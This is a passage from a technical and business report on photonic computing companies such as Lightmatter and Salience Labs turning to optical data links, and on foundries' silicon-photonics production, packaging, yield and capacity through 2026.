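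Lightmatter introduced Envise, its computing product, before Passage, its interconnect product, and kept promoting Envise after Passage appeared. The company now describes its 2021 plan, in hindsight, as solving the interconnect bottleneck first and transforming computation afterwards.

In October 2024 Lightmatter announced a $400 million funding round to prepare Passage, its new priority, for mass deployment in partners' data centres. Investors advised by T. Rowe Price led the round, which valued the company at $4.4 billion, four times its previous valuation, and brought the total raised to $850 million. Hu's *Photonic startup Lightmatter raises $400 million amid AI datacenter boom* described the company as a maker of networking chips and reported that it was considering a stock-market listing. Three months before the round, Lightmatter had hired a former head of investor relations at Nvidia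 as chief financial officer.

In April 2025 Lightmatter published measurements of a working photonic processor in Nature. But its chief executive, Nicholas Harris, opened the company's announcement, *A New Kind of Computer*, by calling the processor a look ahead at what may come. He wrote that the problem to solve today was connecting millions of chips, and that the company was "fully committed" to it. His reason was that memory access and data movement take at least as much of the energy and time of AI work as the arithmetic does, so eliminating nearly all the energy and time spent on arithmetic would still leave much of the total.

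By late 2026 Lightmatter had hardware to show but was still at an early stage of production. In June it joined NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its own. Lightmatter plans to supply the optics between customers' custom accelerators and Nvidia's switches. In October Lightmatter (2026) exhibited two liquid-cooled trays for standard data-centre racks:

| | Switch tray | Accelerator tray |
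| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | A switch with 8 Passage optical engines | 4 accelerators and 2 ordinary processors with 4 Passage optical engines |
| Total data rate | 204.8 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s |
| Rate per engine | 25.6 Tb/s | 25.6 Tb/s |
| Purpose | Testing a route to manufacture, with the contract manufacturer Flex | First proof of concept |

A separate laser module, Guide DR, supplies the light for both trays. Lightmatter planned to send early units of the module to customers for testing, starting in the last quarter of 2026.

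This is roughly on schedule, since both trays use co-packaged optics, which Lightmatter's roadmap lists for 2027. For 2026 the company promised production deployments of a simpler version, with the optics beside the processor's package instead of inside it. No data-centre operator appears to have confirmed publicly that it runs Passage at scale, so it is hard to tell how far those deployments have progressed. There is no newer valuation. In October 2026 Yung still listed the 2024 round as the company's latest stage and gave its headcount as 219.

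### Why a link is easier to sell than a processor

A data link can tolerate more noise than an analog calculation because it uses fewer signal levels. Suppose a signal ranges from 0 to 1. If a link uses two levels, the receiver makes a mistake only when noise shifts the signal by more than 0.5. Many fast links use four levels to send two bits at a time, which reduces the margin to about 0.17. An analog result with 6 effective bits has 64 levels, so a shift of about 0.008 is enough for one level to be read as the next.

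The modulators that Mickeler and colleagues tried as a replacement for softmax had noise of nearly 10% of the signal range at full speed, about ten times what the language model could tolerate. If that noise follows a bell curve, a two-level link with the same modulators would misread about 3 bits in 10 million, which ordinary error correction can repair. A four-level link would misread about 7 symbols in 100, which is far too many. Links therefore also need good components, but these modulators could already carry two-level data at a speed at which they were too noisy for the language model.

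Customers also have less to change. A program that sends data from one GPU to another works the same way over copper or glass, so a link maker doesn't need a counterpart to Envise's compiler. It also doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up Nvidia's processors.

Co-packaged optics are less interchangeable than pluggable transceivers, which are modules that convert between electrical and optical signals and fit any machine with the right socket. The manufacturer has to put co-packaged optics into the package when it assembles the processor, so the processor's designer must plan for them. To join Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, Lightmatter had to adapt its links to Nvidia's optical and electrical technology. The links send data both ways along one fibre, which Lightmatter says halves the number of fibres and connectors.

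Lightmatter is also leading an attempt to standardize these connections. In August 2026 it launched a working group with 18 other companies, including Dell, Qualcomm and Foxconn's connector business, inside the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared data-centre designs (Lightmatter, 2026). The group wants parts from different suppliers to work together in clusters that grow from 72 nodes to more than 1,024.

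According to Dina (2026), in *Lumilens leaves stealth at $5.5bn to fix AI's wiring problem*, a fast signal can travel about a metre and a half over copper, which limits a tightly connected cluster to a few hundred chips. Data centres already use optical links between racks. A site with 400,000 GPUs needs more than 2.4 million transceivers, or about six per GPU.

### The power a link uses

The power of a link is its data rate multiplied by the energy it uses for each bit. Take an accelerator that exchanges 12.8 terabits per second with its neighbours:

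- At 10 picojoules per bit, the links use 12.8 trillion × 10 trillionths of a joule per second, or 128 watts.
- At 2 picojoules per bit, they use 25.6 watts.

The difference is about 102 watts per accelerator, or roughly 10 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000. For a machine like Lightmatter's switch tray, which handles 204.8 terabits per second, the same change would cut link power from about 2,050 watts to 410.

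The 10-picojoule figure is a round number for a conventional link. The 2-picojoule figure for Passage comes from its developer, in Harris's *Reinventing the Physical Layer*. The comparison is fair only if both figures include the laser, which is easy to leave out when it sits in a separate module.

Pluggable transceivers already send data as light, so much of the saving comes from converting the signal closer to the chip. According to SemiAnalysis, the sockets for these modules are usually 15 to 30 centimetres from the processor or switch chip. The electrical signal needs a powerful transmitter to cross that distance. Putting the optics inside the package shortens the electrical path to almost nothing.

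Links also use a lot of energy compared with arithmetic. Sending one 8-bit number takes 80 picojoules at the higher rate and 16 at the lower one. A digital accelerator uses roughly 0.1 to 1 picojoule per multiply-accumulate, including memory access, so sending one number at the higher rate uses as much energy as 80 to 800 of these operations. Links don't completely dominate power use because a well-written program uses each number many times after receiving it. They are still an obvious place to save energy, and doing so doesn't require analog arithmetic.

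### Salience Labs and optical switches

Salience Labs began in 2021 with the phase-change crossbar from Oxford and Münster. By early 2025, when it raised about $30 million, it was developing switches for data centres. In October 2026 Salience Labs (2026) announced another $125 million in a round led by Bullhound Capital. The investment arms of the chip makers AMD and Intel took part, as did the state-owned British Business Bank.

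An optical circuit switch passes light from each incoming fibre to an outgoing one without converting it to electricity. An electronic switch has to convert every signal to electricity, read its destination address and convert it back to light. The optical switch can't read addresses, so other equipment must set up the route in advance.

Moving from computing to switching is a fairly short step, because a switch also effectively multiplies its inputs by a matrix. The matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else. With three fibres, for example, the matrix with the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) sends input 2 to output 1, input 3 to output 2 and input 1 to output 3. A switch needs only "on" and "off" settings, which stay the same for as long as the route lasts, and it has no converters, while a computing chip must hold thousands of weights at precise values between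 0 and 1 and convert every result to digital form.

Loss of light, which limited the size of the crossbar, remains a problem. A switch can avoid much of it by steering the light instead of dividing it equally, but signals still dim in a chip with many ports. An Intel Capital director cited the company's own optical amplification method as one reason for investing.

Vaysh Kewada, the chief executive of Salience Labs, says customers are installing optical links and will need fast optical switches to keep down the cost of running their models. In support, the company cites a forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro that spending on switches for AI networks will total nearly $1 trillion from 2026 to 2030. The forecast covers data-centre switches in general, so it gives little indication of how much of the money will go to optical ones.

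Salience demonstrated a 64-port switch at a European optical communication conference in 2026 and plans versions with 128 and 256 ports. It is preparing for volume manufacturing with partners including the foundry Tower Semiconductor. *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is expanding in Silicon Valley, where many of its likely customers are. In its funding announcement, Salience describes itself as a connectivity company and mentions no plan to return to computing.

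PsiQuantum has taken a similar step while continuing its main project, a quantum computer built from photonic chips. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype with eight ports that loses less light than rival chips. Google already has switches with 136 ports, which steer the light with mirrors. Salience is well ahead of PsiQuantum in number of ports, but both are behind Google.

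### Luminous, LightOn and Optalysys

Luminous Computing started in 2018 with Princeton's microring weight banks. By March 2022, when it raised $105 million, it was proposing an AI supercomputer that calculated with digital chips and used light to move data among them. It argued, as Lightmatter later did, that communication limited AI systems more than arithmetic did. Luminous seems to have wound down without bringing the machine to market. There is no clear public account of why, so its failure is weak evidence about either optical computing or optical links.

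LightOn, a Paris company founded in 2016, left the hardware business. Its optical processor shone a laser through a material that scattered the light, and the scattering multiplied the input by a very large matrix of random numbers. Loading the matrix took almost no energy and no effort, but nobody could choose its entries. Multiplying by a random matrix is useful for compressing data and for some training methods, but it can't replace the multiplications in a finished language model, because those have to use the model's trained weights.

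After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, LightOn began training its own language models, and over the next few years it became a supplier of language-model software for businesses. It listed on the Paris growth market in November 2024 as a software company. Customers can run its software on ordinary GPUs.

The British company Optalysys uses light to compute Fourier transforms, the oldest use of optical computing. It was founded in 2013 to build optical processors for pattern matching and scientific computing. In the early 2020s it turned to fully homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Such calculations take thousands of times longer than ordinary ones. Optalysys says it chose this field because most of the extra work consists of multiplying long polynomials, which Fourier transforms make much faster. It raised £21 million for this work in 2023.

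Optalysys found a market in encryption, where digital processors are slow. Optics suits this work because a lens performs a Fourier transform in a single pass, and the transform never changes, so there are no weights to load. But encryption needs exact answers, and one wrong digit can ruin the result. An optical machine has to split the numbers into pieces small enough for each noisy output to round to the correct whole number, which takes more passes and more conversions.

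### Where the investment went

Lightmatter and Salience moved into a market that was attracting much larger sums than photonic computing.

| Date | Deal | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Lightmatter's funding round | $400 million |
| May 2025 | AMD's purchase of Enosemi | Not disclosed |
| December 2025 | Marvell's agreement to buy Celestial AI | $3.25 billion, plus up to $2.25 billion |
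| March 2026 | Nvidia's investment in Lumentum | $2 billion |
| March 2026 | Nvidia's investment in Coherent | $2 billion |
| 2026 | Two funding rounds at Ayar Labs | $650 million |
| August 2026 | Lumilens's funding round | More than $700 million |
| October 2026 | Salience Labs' funding round | $125 million |

Lumilens was two years old when it announced its round, which valued it at $5.51 billion, more than Lightmatter's last valuation. It raised more in that round than Mythic and EnCharge have raised combined. Lumilens says it is already shipping its first product to a very large operator's live data centres, under a contract worth billions. Its founder, Ankur Singla, told Dina that AI was now limited by how many GPUs a company could connect, rather than how many it could buy. Spark Capital, which co-led the round, had backed Lightmatter in 2018, when Lightmatter's product was still a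 photonic computer.

Marvell, which designs networking chips, said it was buying Celestial AI to connect the processors within large AI systems. Celestial had also started out planning an AI processor before it concentrated on optical links. Yung puts its valuation in February 2025 at $1.2 billion, and ten months later Marvell agreed to pay 2.7 times that up front. Marvell will pay the additional $2.25 billion in full only if Celestial's revenue reaches $2 billion by the end of Marvell's 2029 financial year.

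AMD's purchase of Enosemi, a startup that designed photonic chips, was much smaller. AMD said the team would help it develop co-packaged optics for its AI systems.

On the same day in March 2026, Nvidia announced that it would invest $2 billion in Lumentum, which makes lasers (NVIDIA, 2026), and $2 billion in Coherent, which makes lasers and optical networking products (NVIDIA, 2026). Both nonexclusive agreements include a commitment to buy billions of dollars' worth of products and rights to future production capacity, which suggests that Nvidia was worried about shortages.

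Nvidia had also invested in Ayar Labs, alongside AMD and Intel. Ayar has worked on optical links since 2015 and had no computing product to abandon. According to Telecompaper's *Ayar Labs adds USD 150 million in venture funding* (2026), Ayar raised $500 million in March 2026 and another $150 million later that year to support manufacturing.

This spending is good evidence that large chip makers want optical links, but much weaker evidence that they will buy them from Lightmatter. AMD and Marvell now own photonic design teams, and Nvidia has its own optical technology and several outside suppliers. Harris has predicted that within a few years all the world's AI GPUs will be built on Passage, but these deals don't make that likely.

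### A retreat or a way to pay for computing

The simplest interpretation of these changes is that optical computing didn't work well enough to sell. Lightmatter spent years on Envise, then raised its largest round for Passage. Its website lets visitors explore Passage and Guide, its laser product, but offers only updates on Envise. Its roadmap puts a complete photonic system, including Envise, at "2030+", at least ten years after the processor's debut. Salience and LightOn haven't announced any plan to return to optical computing.

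Lightmatter maintains that links come first because they solve the more urgent problem, and that the same technology will later make photonic computing possible. Harris's argument against carbon nanotube processors in *A New Kind of Computer* supports this view. He dismisses them because the wires between components use about half the energy, so better components can at most double the efficiency. The same limit applies to photonic multiplication as long as data movement takes half the energy of an AI system. Links that use less energy would raise the limit.

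How far they would raise it depends on which kind of data movement uses the most energy. Suppose a system uses 100 units of energy, 50 for arithmetic and 50 for moving data, and new links cut the energy of communication between chips to a fifth, as in the change from 10 to 2 picojoules per bit. The table compares a system where all 50 units for moving data go to communication between chips with one where 30 of them go to fetching data from memory, which the links don't improve.

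| Energy used | No memory access | 30 units for memory access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| With the new links | 60 | 84 |
| With the new links and free arithmetic | 10 | 34 |
| Improvement from free arithmetic | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |

Without the new links, free arithmetic would improve either system twofold. The links therefore make a photonic processor much more attractive in the first system but only slightly more attractive in the second, which is closer to a language model that writes one token at a time. Harris acknowledges that the memory problem has no clear practical solution. Real photonic arithmetic is also not free, because it needs converters.

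The money from links could still pay for better photonic processors. Both products need reliable lasers, low-loss fibre connections and ways of stacking photonic and electronic chips, and Lightmatter can develop these with customers who want them now. It has manufacturing partnerships for Passage with the foundry GlobalFoundries and the packaging company Amkor. Lightelligence sells both links and processors. But a link business doesn't have to solve the problem of analog precision, so its engineers have little reason to work on it. Lightmatter hasn't disclosed its spending on Envise, which would best show how seriously it takes the later stage of its plan.

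Precision may become less of an obstacle to photonic computing over time. Harris points out that AI hardware has gone from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits, while the energy of photonic computing rises at least exponentially with the number of bits. If power rises fourfold per bit, going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the power of a noise-limited converter about 256-fold. The same change shrinks a digital multiplier only to about a quarter of its size. The actual advantage for photonics would be smaller than this comparison, because the sum of many 4-bit products needs more than 4 bits at the output.

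## Chip makers open photonic production lines, 2015 to 2026

Start-ups that compute with light depend on the same factories as those that use it to carry data. In 2015 many of those factories were research lines that made chips in small batches. By 2026 GlobalFoundries, Tower Semiconductor, UMC and TSMC were producing photonic chips in volume, mainly for data links. The new lines give computing companies better-tested components, but customers who make data links decide what the foundries develop and have reserved much of the capacity.

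### From shared wafers to commercial processes

A university group rarely needs a whole silicon wafer, and the masks that print a design on it are expensive. Research lines therefore offered shared runs, in which many groups put their designs on one set of masks, split the cost and each received a small batch of chips. Imec in Belgium, AIM Photonics in New York State and Advanced Micro Foundry (AMF) in Singapore ran three of the best-known services. Shared runs suited experiments, but not a company that had to deliver thousands of identical chips.

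GlobalFoundries acquired IBM's photonic technology and engineers when it bought IBM's chip business in 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) foundry roadmaps*. By 2021 it had two photonic processes. SemiAnalysis described the older one, 90WG, as already in use for data-centre and telecom links. The newer one, 45CLO, could also put drivers and amplifiers on the same chip as the modulators and detectors.

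GlobalFoundries launched its Fotonix platform in March 2022. In *GlobalFoundries Fotonix, The Leading Silicon Photonics Foundry For Co-packaged Optics And Processing*, Patel (2022) took the name to cover both processes and their packaging. The announced partners included Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell, the optical-link start-up Ayar Labs, and two quantum-computing companies, PsiQuantum and Xanadu. Lightmatter was the only partner building an AI processor that calculated with light.

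The research lines then became part of the commercial ones. GlobalFoundries bought AMF in 2025, and UMC, a large Taiwanese foundry, licensed imec's iSiPP300 process, according to Counterpoint Research's *Silicon Photonics Fab Wars Light Up as UMC Takes on TSMC* (2026). Intel developed its photonics for its own products. In 2022 it agreed to buy Tower, an Israeli foundry specializing in analog chips, for $5.4 billion, but dropped the deal in 2023 after failing to get Chinese approval in time.

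On its own, Tower more than doubled its photonic revenue to $228 million in 2025 (Bajarin, *TSMC COUPE*, 2026). It was aiming for an annual rate of $1.1 billion in photonic revenue in the last quarter of 2026, nearly half of the $2.4 billion rate it expected for the whole company (Globes, *Tower hiring 150 employees in Israel*, 2026). GlobalFoundries expected about $500 million from photonics in 2026 and an annual rate of about $1 billion by the end of 2027 (Johansen, *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). The $500 million would be about 7% of GlobalFoundries' revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales.

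### How designers use a process design kit

To use a foundry's design kit, a designer places the kit's parts in layout software, joins them with light channels and simulates the circuit. A program checks every shape against the foundry's rules before the design goes to manufacturing. In 2021 GlobalFoundries' kit included several modulators, silicon and silicon nitride light channels, devices for handling polarized light, and structures for attaching fibres and lasers. Cadence, Synopsys and Ansys, three large suppliers of design software, worked with the company on the kit. GlobalFoundries has since added design and simulation tools from Flexcompute.

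The rules matter because photonic circuits have curved shapes with a lot of empty space between them, while factories designed their polishing steps for dense, rectangular electronic circuits. Where the pattern is sparse, polishing can wear a hollow in the surface and remove part of a light channel, as Vikas Gupta of GlobalFoundries explains in SEMI's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) at Scale* (2026).

A designer can also draw a part that isn't in the kit, but then has to make it, measure it and correct it, and each round takes months. Important customers can get the process itself changed. Cisco developed a custom kit with GlobalFoundries, and PsiQuantum paid for six new machines for a process it designed with GlobalFoundries. Ayar Labs had its requirements built into Fotonix because it had worked with the foundry from the start. Most computing start-ups have too little money and too few orders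 to ask for such changes.

### TSMC's COUPE, step by step

TSMC came to the market later than GlobalFoundries, with a product called COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine). An optical engine is a small unit that turns electrical signals into light and back. TSMC builds one as follows:

1. It makes a photonic chip with the light channels, modulators and detectors on an old 65-nanometre process. A finer process would not shrink these parts much, because the wavelength of the light sets their size.
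2. It makes an electronic chip with the drivers and amplifiers on a 6-nanometre process.
3. It bonds the electronic chip on top of the photonic one by joining their copper pads directly, without solder bumps. TSMC says this cuts power by 40% at the same speed, or raises speed by 170% at the same power.
4. It or a partner attaches optical fibres. Some fibres carry the data, and others bring in light from separate lasers, because silicon cannot produce laser light efficiently.
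5. The finished engine goes onto a circuit board, into a switch's package or, eventually, right beside a processor.

The process sizes come from Bajarin. Tom's Hardware gives 65 nanometres for the electronic chip, probably by mixing up the two.

The last step has three versions, and each shortens the electrical path:

| Version | Position of the engine | Data rate | TSMC's claim against pluggable modules | Timing |
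| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On circuit board | Inside a pluggable module | 1.6 Tb/s | – | Qualification planned for 2025 |
| On substrate | Beside a switch chip, on the base of the same package | 6.4 Tb/s | Twice the power efficiency, a tenth of the delay | Planned for 2026 |
| On interposer | Beside a processor, on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring | 12.8 Tb/s | Five times the power efficiency, a twentieth of the delay | Exploratory, no date |

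All three use microring modulators, which retune when a small voltage is applied. Each change of level sends two bits, so a ring sending 200 gigabits per second must change level about 100 billion times a second. The circuit-board version has eight such channels, for a total of 1.6 terabits per second, and the interposer version has 64, for 12.8 terabits per second.

TSMC's targets vary between presentations. SETN's *台積電COUPE技術來了 報告一次看*, a Taiwanese report on a trade show in September 2026, gives 3.2 terabits per second for 2026 and 51.2 for an unspecified later date. Neither number matches a stage in the table, and they may be totals for both directions or for several engines.

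### What is in production and what is planned

In April 2026 TSMC expected to start mass production of COUPE that year. It named testing on the wafer, attaching the fibres and assembling fast optical packages as obstacles to putting optics into packages in large numbers (TrendForce's *Silicon Photonics Race Intensifies as TSMC Targets 2026 COUPE Production* (2026)). In July 2026 TrendForce's *Mass Production and Capacity Expansion Accelerate, Reshaping the Foundry Landscape* reported that COUPE had entered mass production, but did not specify which version.

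GlobalFoundries and Tower are in volume production, as their revenue shows. UMC delivered its first mass-produced photonic wafers from its Singapore factory in July 2026. They were for one customer, SILITH, which had developed the 1.6-terabit technology with UMC over 18 months. UMC's own photonic platform is due in 2027. Tower is converting a factory in Japan, where mass production is also due in 2027. In China, CanSemi has finished building a photonic line.

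The table covers the four companies that Tom's Hardware considers to have a serious public strategy for co-packaged optics. Entries from 2027 onwards are plans.

| Year | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | GlobalFoundries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | – | – | Prototype link chip, 2 Tb/s each way | – |
| 2026 | COUPE production; 200 Gb/s rings; 0.5 Tb/s per mm of chip edge | Photonic chips for pluggable modules, about 10 pJ per bit | – | SCALE optical engine launched, with 50 and 100 Gb/s rings |
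| 2027 | – | Stacked optical engine, 5 pJ per bit | – | Photonic capacity roughly tripled |
| 2028 | 1 Tb/s per mm | Engine in a switch's package | – | Silicon interposers for TSMC |
| 2029 | 2 Tb/s per mm, several wavelengths | Engine beside a processor, 2 pJ per bit | – | – |
| 2030 | 400 Gb/s rings, 4 Tb/s per mm | Lasers in the package too | – | – |
| No date | Engine on interposer | – | Next version, 200 Gb/s per channel | – |

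Samsung has the most detailed timetable but has produced the least so far. Its stacked engine, due in 2027, is roughly equivalent to TSMC's circuit-board version, so Samsung is at least a year behind TSMC. It hopes to win customers by offering memory, processors, packaging and photonics together, whereas TSMC makes no memory. Intel's 2024 prototype used 8 pairs of fibres, each carrying 8 wavelengths at 32 gigabits per second per wavelength. No customer has adopted it commercially, probably because each channel was slow.

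GlobalFoundries' SCALE is a reference design that customers can adapt. It has run with 16 wavelengths in one fibre. At 100 gigabits per second each, these would carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. The company has no process fine enough for the most advanced electronic chips, so another foundry would have to make those.

None of these milestones involves computing. The foundries measure success in bits per second, picojoules per bit and bandwidth per millimetre, and their roadmaps have no targets for analog precision or matrix size.

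### What a computing company can reuse

By 2021, Lightmatter had built a computing chip on a process designed for optical links. GlobalFoundries made Lightmatter's photonic core on that process, 90WG, and its control chip, with stacked memory, on an ordinary 14-nanometre process, then joined the two. The core needed waveguides, splitters, modulators and detectors, which a process for optical links has to provide.

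The modulators are faster than a computing chip needs. A chip that runs at 1 gigahertz, like Lightelligence's first PACE, changes its inputs 1 billion times a second, about a hundredth of the rate of TSMC's new rings. Holding each value a hundred times longer lets the detector average out noise. If the noise is purely random, it falls tenfold, which adds about three effective bits. A modulator that can barely separate four levels at full speed (2 bits) might then reach about 5 bits. Averaging doesn't correct slow drift or the curve in the modulator's response, so the chip still needs calibration.

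Detectors carry over almost unchanged, because they respond to total power in either job.

Better bonding may help computing companies more than it helps link makers. A 64 × 64 multiplier has 4,096 weights, and each needs at least one electrical connection to set it. The spacing of the connections therefore limits how tightly a designer can pack the weights:

| Spacing | Area per connection | Area for 4,096 connections |
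| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 µm (coarsest in SCALE) | 12,100 µm² | 50 mm² |
| 45 µm (SCALE goes slightly finer) | 2,025 µm² | 8.3 mm² |
| 10 µm (Samsung's plan for 2028) | 100 µm² | 0.4 mm² |

An interferometer mesh like MIT's takes about 20,000 square micrometres per weight, so even the coarsest bonding is fine enough. Princeton's microrings take only 625 square micrometres, so connections 45 micrometres apart would make a ring multiplier more than three times larger than its optics require. Connections 10 micrometres apart would no longer limit its size. Link makers are paying to develop this finer bonding, which a ring-based computing chip would need just as much.

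Computing companies can also reuse some of the testing developed for optical links. Foundries are learning to test chips on the wafer by shining light into them through gratings or tiny mirrors on the surface, so they can reject bad ones early. But a link test only has to show that each channel carries data with few enough errors. A computing company also needs to know how accurately it can set every weight and how much neighbouring weights disturb one another, and it will probably have to develop that test itself.

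### What the standard kits may lack

The most obvious gap for interferometer meshes is the lack of large arrays of low-loss phase shifters. In a link, light might pass through five components between laser and detector. If each loses 0.2 decibels, 79% of the light remains after the total loss of 1 decibel, compared with 0.3% in a 64-channel mesh. A component that works well in a link can therefore lose too much light for use in a large mesh. The power used by heaters also adds up. At 10 milliwatts each, a few dozen heaters use less than a watt, but 4,096 use 41 watts.

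None of the four roadmaps includes phase-change material, which stored the weights in the Oxford and Münster crossbar. Optical links don't need a material that stores a level of light absorption. Adding it would also bring new materials into a factory where contamination could ruin other customers' chips, so a foundry needs a strong reason to allow it. The roadmaps also omit metasurfaces, the fine optical structures behind Neurophos's modulators. A designer may be able to form some of them from a factory's normal layers, but would have no tested models to work from.

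Lithium niobate has better prospects because makers of optical links want it too. UMC is exploring thin films of the material with SILITH, and Counterpoint Research lists it among the next steps on UMC's roadmap. UMC also took part in an $80 million funding round at HyperLight, a Harvard spin-out that specializes in lithium niobate, as Dina (2026) reports in *HyperLight raises $80mn to scale TFLN photonics for AI*. Q.ANT set up its own production line rather than wait for the large foundries.

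In July 2026, TechNews' *輝達暫棄台積電 COUPE 方案* (2026) reported a market rumour that Nvidia had set aside TSMC's COUPE for the time being and would use Tower's process. The supposed reasons were trouble with a grating that couples light in from fibres and slow work on TSMC's kit for silicon nitride. The rumour appears to be unconfirmed. If it is true, even the world's largest AI chip maker could not get a kit finished on time, although every link maker wants the parts involved. A start-up that wants a part no link needs should expect a much longer wait.

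US government funding may widen the choice of materials. In July 2026 the government signed a letter of intent to give GlobalFoundries $300 million for photonics research in return for a 1% stake, according to SiliconANGLE's *GlobalFoundries to receive $300M in federal funding for silicon photonics research* (2026). The money is for new optical materials, wafer technologies and packaging (Design And Reuse's *GlobalFoundries Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results*). SiliconANGLE adds that the work will concentrate on co-packaged optics, so any benefit to optical computing companies would be mostly incidental.

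### Foundries for analog memory

Analog memory companies face a similar choice between standard and special processes. Several foundries, including GlobalFoundries and UMC, can put flash cells on a logic chip, generally under licence from Mythic's supplier, Silicon Storage Technology. Embedded flash is rarely available below 28 nanometres, mainly because writing to flash takes much higher voltages than modern logic can withstand. Mythic's planned Vanguard avoids this problem by using separate analog and digital chips from different foundries.

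Resistive memory shrinks further, and TSMC has developed it for 22- and 12-nanometre processes, the same two sizes that TetraMem uses. Weebit Nano offers its version through the American foundry SkyWater, on a much older 130-nanometre process. Foundries developed these cells to store digital data, so they usually guarantee that a cell will hold a 0 or a 1 for years. Analog designers want 16 or more levels from the same cell and have to measure how stable those levels are themselves, much as photonic designers have to measure the precision of a link modulator.

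EnCharge's capacitors need no special process, because the designer can form them from the metal wiring and insulation that every logic chip already has. Every logic foundry also offers SRAM, which stores the weights. EnCharge could therefore switch foundries by redrawing the chip, and the new foundry wouldn't need to add a material.

| Type of cell | Special manufacturing steps | Main dependence |
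| --- | --- | --- |
| Flash | Yes | A licensed cell and a process of 28 nm or older |
| Resistive | Yes | A foundry that offers the material, with analog behaviour not guaranteed |
| Capacitor and SRAM | No | Access to ordinary logic capacity |

EnCharge's approach takes up more chip area, but that may be a good trade for a small company, because it can change suppliers and move to finer processes along with the rest of the industry.

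### Yield, packaging and cost

Commercial production makes photonic chips more mature. At its factory in Malta, New York, GlobalFoundries makes them with more than 90% of the machines it uses for ordinary chips, and only a few special steps need separate equipment. Photonic customers therefore benefit from process control that much larger businesses have already paid for. UMC has also moved from 8-inch to 12-inch photonic wafers, which have 2.25 times the area.

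Repeatability matters especially for microrings, because correcting small differences between them takes so much power. A foundry that makes rings for optical links has an incentive to reduce those differences, because the correction adds to the energy the link uses per bit. Reducing them would also lower the power used by a ring-based multiplier. The foundries haven't published figures on ring variation that would show how much they have reduced it.

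A large multiplier also needs a much lower defect rate than a link. If each optical element has a 99.99% chance of working, 99.7% of link engines with 32 elements will have no defects, compared with only 66% of 64 × 64 multipliers, which have 4,096 elements. Training can work around a few dead weights, so the company might still sell many of the defective chips, but each would need its own correction.

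Packaging adds further risk. Nvidia's Quantum-X800 switch contains 72 optical engines and 18 external light sources, according to Bajarin. If each engine had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, all 72 would work in only 48% of the switches. At 99.9%, the share would be 93%. This is why GlobalFoundries tests at several points during assembly and tries to remove bad parts before it adds more expensive components.

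The fibres are the least chip-like part of the job. A fibre is 125 micrometres wide, and it has to line up with a channel less than a micrometre across. Gupta describes three ways to do this:

- In active alignment, a machine moves the fibre while measuring the light, then fixes it where the signal is strongest. This is accurate but slow.
- In passive alignment, the fibre drops into a groove etched in the chip.
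- In vision-based alignment, cameras line up marks on the chip with marks on the part that holds the fibre.

Detachable fibres also help, because workers don't have to move a chip through the whole factory with fragile glass fibres attached. A photonic computing chip can use all these methods. It also shares the heat problem, because the optics sit next to a hot processor. The lasers usually have to be placed elsewhere because they work badly at high temperatures.

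Despite this work, co-packaged optics still cost at least 10% more than comparable pluggable modules, by Bajarin's estimate, with the optical engines accounting for about 45% of the cost of materials. Customers buying optical links accept the extra cost because co-packaged optics save power and space. A photonic computing company would have to charge for the same difficult packaging while customers were still deciding whether they wanted its processor.

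### Changing foundries

A second foundry protects a photonic company if its first one raises prices, falls behind or loses interest. Four foundries are in volume production and Samsung is preparing to join them, but switching is hard because the parts in each foundry's design kit differ in size, loss and response. Moving a design means choosing new parts, simulating everything again and paying for another tape-out.

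Ayar Labs shows that a company can move to another foundry's production line. In 2022 Patel wrote that Ayar made its chips at GlobalFoundries and seemed to have no intention of leaving. On 2 December 2026 Ayar and the chip designer MediaTek announced that a family of optical engines had taped out on COUPE (Photonics Online's *Ayar Labs And MediaTek Collaborate To Tape Out Portfolio Of Optical Engines*). The move also changed the design, since Ayar had earlier put the optics and electronics on a single chip, whereas COUPE stacks two. Ayar had also raised $650 million that year, which few photonic computing companies could match.

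Standards will make it easier to swap one supplier's optical links for another's. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and OpenAI, among others, back a common specification for optical signals between processors, and both SCALE and some of Ayar's new engines follow it. The specification doesn't help companies building photonic computers, because no standard describes how a photonic multiplier should represent a number.

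Bajarin doubts that customers will have much choice even for links. He argues that neither GlobalFoundries nor Tower can match TSMC's combination of fine electronic processes and advanced packaging, and that customers who build their designs and tests around TSMC will find it increasingly hard to leave. An agreement in 2026 supports part of his argument. Under the five-year, $2 billion contract, GlobalFoundries, one of TSMC's main photonic competitors, will make silicon interposers for TSMC's packages, with volume production due in the first half of 2028.

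The rumour that Nvidia, a leading customer, is moving from TSMC to Tower suggests the opposite, but Nvidia can afford to develop with several foundries at once. Lightmatter's 2021 chip relied on GlobalFoundries for the photonic core, the control chip and the stacking.

Processes can also move or disappear. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018, so customers who needed it had to go elsewhere. In 2021 its 45CLO photonic process ran in a factory in East Fishkill, New York, that it had already agreed to sell to the chip maker onsemi, and its photonic work has since moved to Malta, also in New York. Customers usually have to test their chips again after a move like this. AMF's customers now depend on a company that is merging AMF's production into its own photonic platform. There are precedents for this risk in neighbouring businesses, but no photonic computing company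 seems to have said publicly that it lost a product this way.

### Capacity reserved for large customers

The evidence is strongest on capacity. In May 2026 Tower Semiconductor (2026) announced photonic contracts worth $1.3 billion for 2027 with its largest customers, who had already paid $290 million, or 22% of the total, to reserve capacity. They had also committed to buy more in 2028. The 2027 contracts exceed the $1.1 billion annual revenue rate that Tower was aiming for at the end of 2026, so it has to expand to fulfil them. Further demand comes from its more than 50 active photonic customers (Semiconductor Today's *Tower signs customer contracts for $1.3bn silicon photonics revenue for 2027* (2026)).

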